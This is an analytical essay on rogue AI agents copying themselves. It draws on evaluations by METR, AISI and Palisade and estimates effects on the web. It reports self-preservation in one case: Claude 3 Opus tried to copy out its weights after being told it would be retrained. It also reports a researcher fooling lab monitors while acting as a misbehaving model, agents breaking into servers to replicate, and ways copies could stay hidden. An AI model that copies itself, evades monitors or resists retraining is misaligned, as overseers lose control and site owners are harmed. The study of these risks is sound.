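Closed models would have to escape from the companies that run them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they monitor them. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, though it expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The July 2026 attack on Hugging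 Face, which faded within days, fits METR's description of a small rogue deployment that is not highly robust.

One test suggests why robustness is hard to achieve. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have raised an alarm almost immediately. A model has to do much of its planning in text that a monitor can read.

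These conclusions depend on voluntary cooperation from the companies, which could redact confidential information or withdraw without public notice. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

A model that can escape may never try to, and AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. Attempts do occur when researchers create a reason for them. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to copy out its weights, the file of parameters that makes up a model, in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group.

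The population can also arise from a model without such motives. A person can download a model, tell it to earn money and copy itself, and then lose control of the copies. Most of the agents in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario discussed below, start this way.

### Making a copy

AISI measures the necessary skills with RepliBench, whose 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running there. On 11 of the groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%.

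AISI adds that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and some use simulated payment companies and cloud providers. In 2025, AISI found that models struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at starting copies of themselves and keeping those copies running.

RepliBench tests each skill separately, but a real agent would need all of them in sequence. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Retrying would not help if the same identity check stopped every attempt. Because passing every test would not prove that a model can replicate, AISI treats the tests mainly as a way to rule replication out.

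Air and colleagues, most of them at the research group Palisade, tested more of the sequence at once. They told agents to break into a test server, copy a complete model onto it and start the model there. The usual figures leave out runs in which the model refused to take part, so the table also gives the share of all runs that succeeded.

| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
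|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (free to download) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (free to download) | 33% | 27% |

The improvement within a year is striking, but only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

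The servers were easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details that a real website would rarely expose. The researchers also told the agents which machine to attack. On the internet, an agent would have to find a vulnerable server that also had suitable AI chips, and few servers have them. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle.

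### How fast copies could multiply

Suppose that each copy makes *a* attempts a day, that an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that a copy survives for *L* days. On average it produces

R = a × p × L

new copies before somebody shuts it down. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

In the Palisade tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If each agent made one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeded 81% of the time, the population would multiply by 1.81 each round, and one agent would become about 13,000 after 16 rounds, or 12 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports the same number from Palisade's public simulator, which assumes unlimited targets. The researchers call this number an upper limit.

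A population of copies could sustain itself even if it spread much more slowly. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If each copy lasted 10 days and tried to copy itself once a day, just over 10% of attempts would need to succeed.

But detection might come much sooner. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, says an agent would have to send about 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine. If that traffic exposed each copy within a day, and each copy made one attempt a day, even a 90% success rate would be too low for the number of copies to keep growing. Whether agents spread depends as much on how closely people watch their networks as on the agents' skill.

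### Renting a model instead of copying it

An agent can avoid the large file transfer by renting access to a model over the internet. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, applies this idea to OpenClaw, the program that ran the agent in the Matplotlib case. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. To replicate, the agent only has to copy the text files to a new server, install OpenClaw there and connect it to a model.

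The technical part of self-copying is easy for current models, and some hosting services are free. Paying for the model is harder. The essay lists experiments in which agents try to support themselves through small jobs, prediction markets or new cryptocurrencies. Many fail, and the real successes are hard to tell from advertising.

These agents are easier to stop because they depend on more companies. The essay describes several ways to do it:

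- The hosting company can switch off the server.
- The model's provider can refuse the agent's requests.
- Banks and payment companies can cut off its money, although this is harder with cryptocurrency.
- Security researchers can look for flaws in the software that runs it.

At the time of the essay, only the most advanced models could keep an agent working for long periods, so a few providers could have stopped almost all such agents. Their ability to do so will shrink as free models improve, because agents can switch models. Collins (2026) reports in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that an agent has already done this without being told to.

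Copies could also differ slightly in their text files, and the versions that spread best would become more common. Jenny described this process in her article on AI weeds. The essay compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, which cost a lot of money and eroded trust without threatening civilisation. It predicts scams, heavy use of computing power and bandwidth, and large amounts of spam.

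People also have to know what is attacking them before they can shut it down. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack. RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second round, set about a week later. One of the main needs that emerged was to work out who was behind the attack, and Hugging Face faced the same problem in July.

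### What 100,000 agents would add to the web

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a story with forecasts, describes about 100,000 rogue agents in operation by November 2026. Its first wave of rogue agents appears in mid-2026, which has not happened so far. The number is still worth testing because the scale METR considers dangerous gives the same figure if each H100 can run ten agents at once.

The estimate here rests on three assumptions, none of which comes from a measurement:

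- There are 100,000 agents.
- Each publishes 50 web pages a day.
- Each sends one request a second to other people's websites.

Together, the agents would publish 5 million pages a day, or 150 million in a 30-day month. The Common Crawl releases used for *Olmo 3* averaged 2.4 billion pages. If the crawler found all of the agents' pages, they would make up about 6% of a monthly release. It would probably find far fewer, because a crawl covers only part of the web and new pages with few links are easy to miss. If it found one page in ten, the share would be 0.6%. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of crawled pages already contained AI text in August 2026.

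The agents would also send 100,000 requests a second. Cloudflare alone handled more than 80 million a second on average in 2025, so the agents would add about 0.1% to its load if all their requests went through its network. A million agents, the number the scenario reaches in early 2027, would add about 1%.

These averages assume that the agents spread their requests across many websites. If they used 10 million sites, each would receive one request every 100 seconds, which no owner would notice. If they used only 1,000, each would receive 100 requests a second, twice what a small site could serve, assuming its server can build 50 pages a second.

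It would take very few of the 100,000 agents to reproduce the strains that earlier cases put on small sites and projects.

| Earlier case | Agents needed to match it |
|---|---|
| Nearly a million requests a day to the Semantic Lab's database | 11 |
| 13,000 edits to DSEWiki in a week | 37 |
| 250 poisoned documents, written in one day | 5 |
| One vulnerability report a day to curl | 1, with a single report a day |

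The third row covers only the writing. If one page in eighty got through the filters, as with *Olmo 3*, the job would take 400 agents one day. If ten agents each sent curl one report a day, checking the reports would take about 35 hours a day.

Agents might well gather on the same sites, as OpenAI's did on DSEWiki, because copies of one model with similar tasks are likely to search in similar ways. A population too small to show up in Cloudflare's statistics could therefore put a wiki or a research database out of service.

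### Whether the agents would publish or hide

Fifty pages a day is probably too many for an agent that only wants to make money. With ten agents on each H100, at the rental price above, computing costs each agent about $6 to $10 a day. To cover that from publishing alone, each page would have to earn 12 to 20 cents, which takes 24 to 40 views at an assumed $5 in advertising income per 1,000 views. Some pages would get that many. The mostly machine-written sites in *DeGenTWeb* suggest that people already consider this business worthwhile, but those people can sign contracts with advertising companies, while a rogue agent would need a false identity to do so.

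In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, 70% of the agents do nothing except earn money, legally or illegally. Most of them might have little reason to publish anything. Email fraud may pay better, and its messages do not end up in a web crawl.

Some agents would still have reasons to publish. *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026) describes parts of the internet filling up with agents that talk to one another, for purposes that include cryptocurrency scams. Others may need somewhere to share answers, as OpenAI's agents did. If 5% of the 100,000 agents published at the assumed rate, they would produce 7.5 million pages a month. That would be at most 0.3% of a Common Crawl release, but about 25 times the Pravda network's average monthly output in 2024. The agents' effect on training data would depend on whether they wrote about the same obscure subjects.

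Keeping its traffic low would also help an agent survive. One request a second adds up to 86,400 a day, far more than most tasks require. Site owners and hosting companies would probably find the agents that send the most requests first, so the surviving agents would tend to send fewer. The global traffic estimate therefore looks too high.

Agents' need to stay hidden offers less protection to small sites. An agent only has to limit its activity where somebody is watching, and on several of the sites that OpenAI's agents used, nobody noticed them for months. An agent can also spread its requests so that one request a second over 1,000 sites means a visit to each site about every 17 minutes. The visits become a problem only when many agents choose the same site, which they could not easily prevent if they were hiding from each other as well as from people.

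*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists excessive use of resources and disruption of other critical services among the risks of self-replication, especially when an agent ignores the limits set for it. A hidden agent running on a stolen server takes computing power from the owner even if it publishes nothing.

Defenders will also have AI, as Hugging Face already did, which is probably the best reason to doubt that a rogue population would keep growing. Automated systems could look for servers that constantly send requests to a model provider, or for the transfer of a 100-gigabyte model. This would lower both the success rate *p* and the survival time *L* in the formula above. The Decoder reports that Palisade expects AI agents to dominate both attack and defence, and that the balance between them is still an open question.

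*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that hosting companies, model providers and financial services should plan their responses now, because a small population of similar agents is easier to eliminate than a large and varied one. Legitimate agents complicate these responses because they also rent servers and send constant requests to models.

Some sites would get better defences much later than others. A large hosting company can buy an AI system that checks every server, whereas DSEWiki relied on a volunteer who deleted pages by hand. Rogue agents would have more reason to move to old wikis and neglected servers as better-defended services become harder to use, and the owners of those neglected sites may not look at the logs for months.
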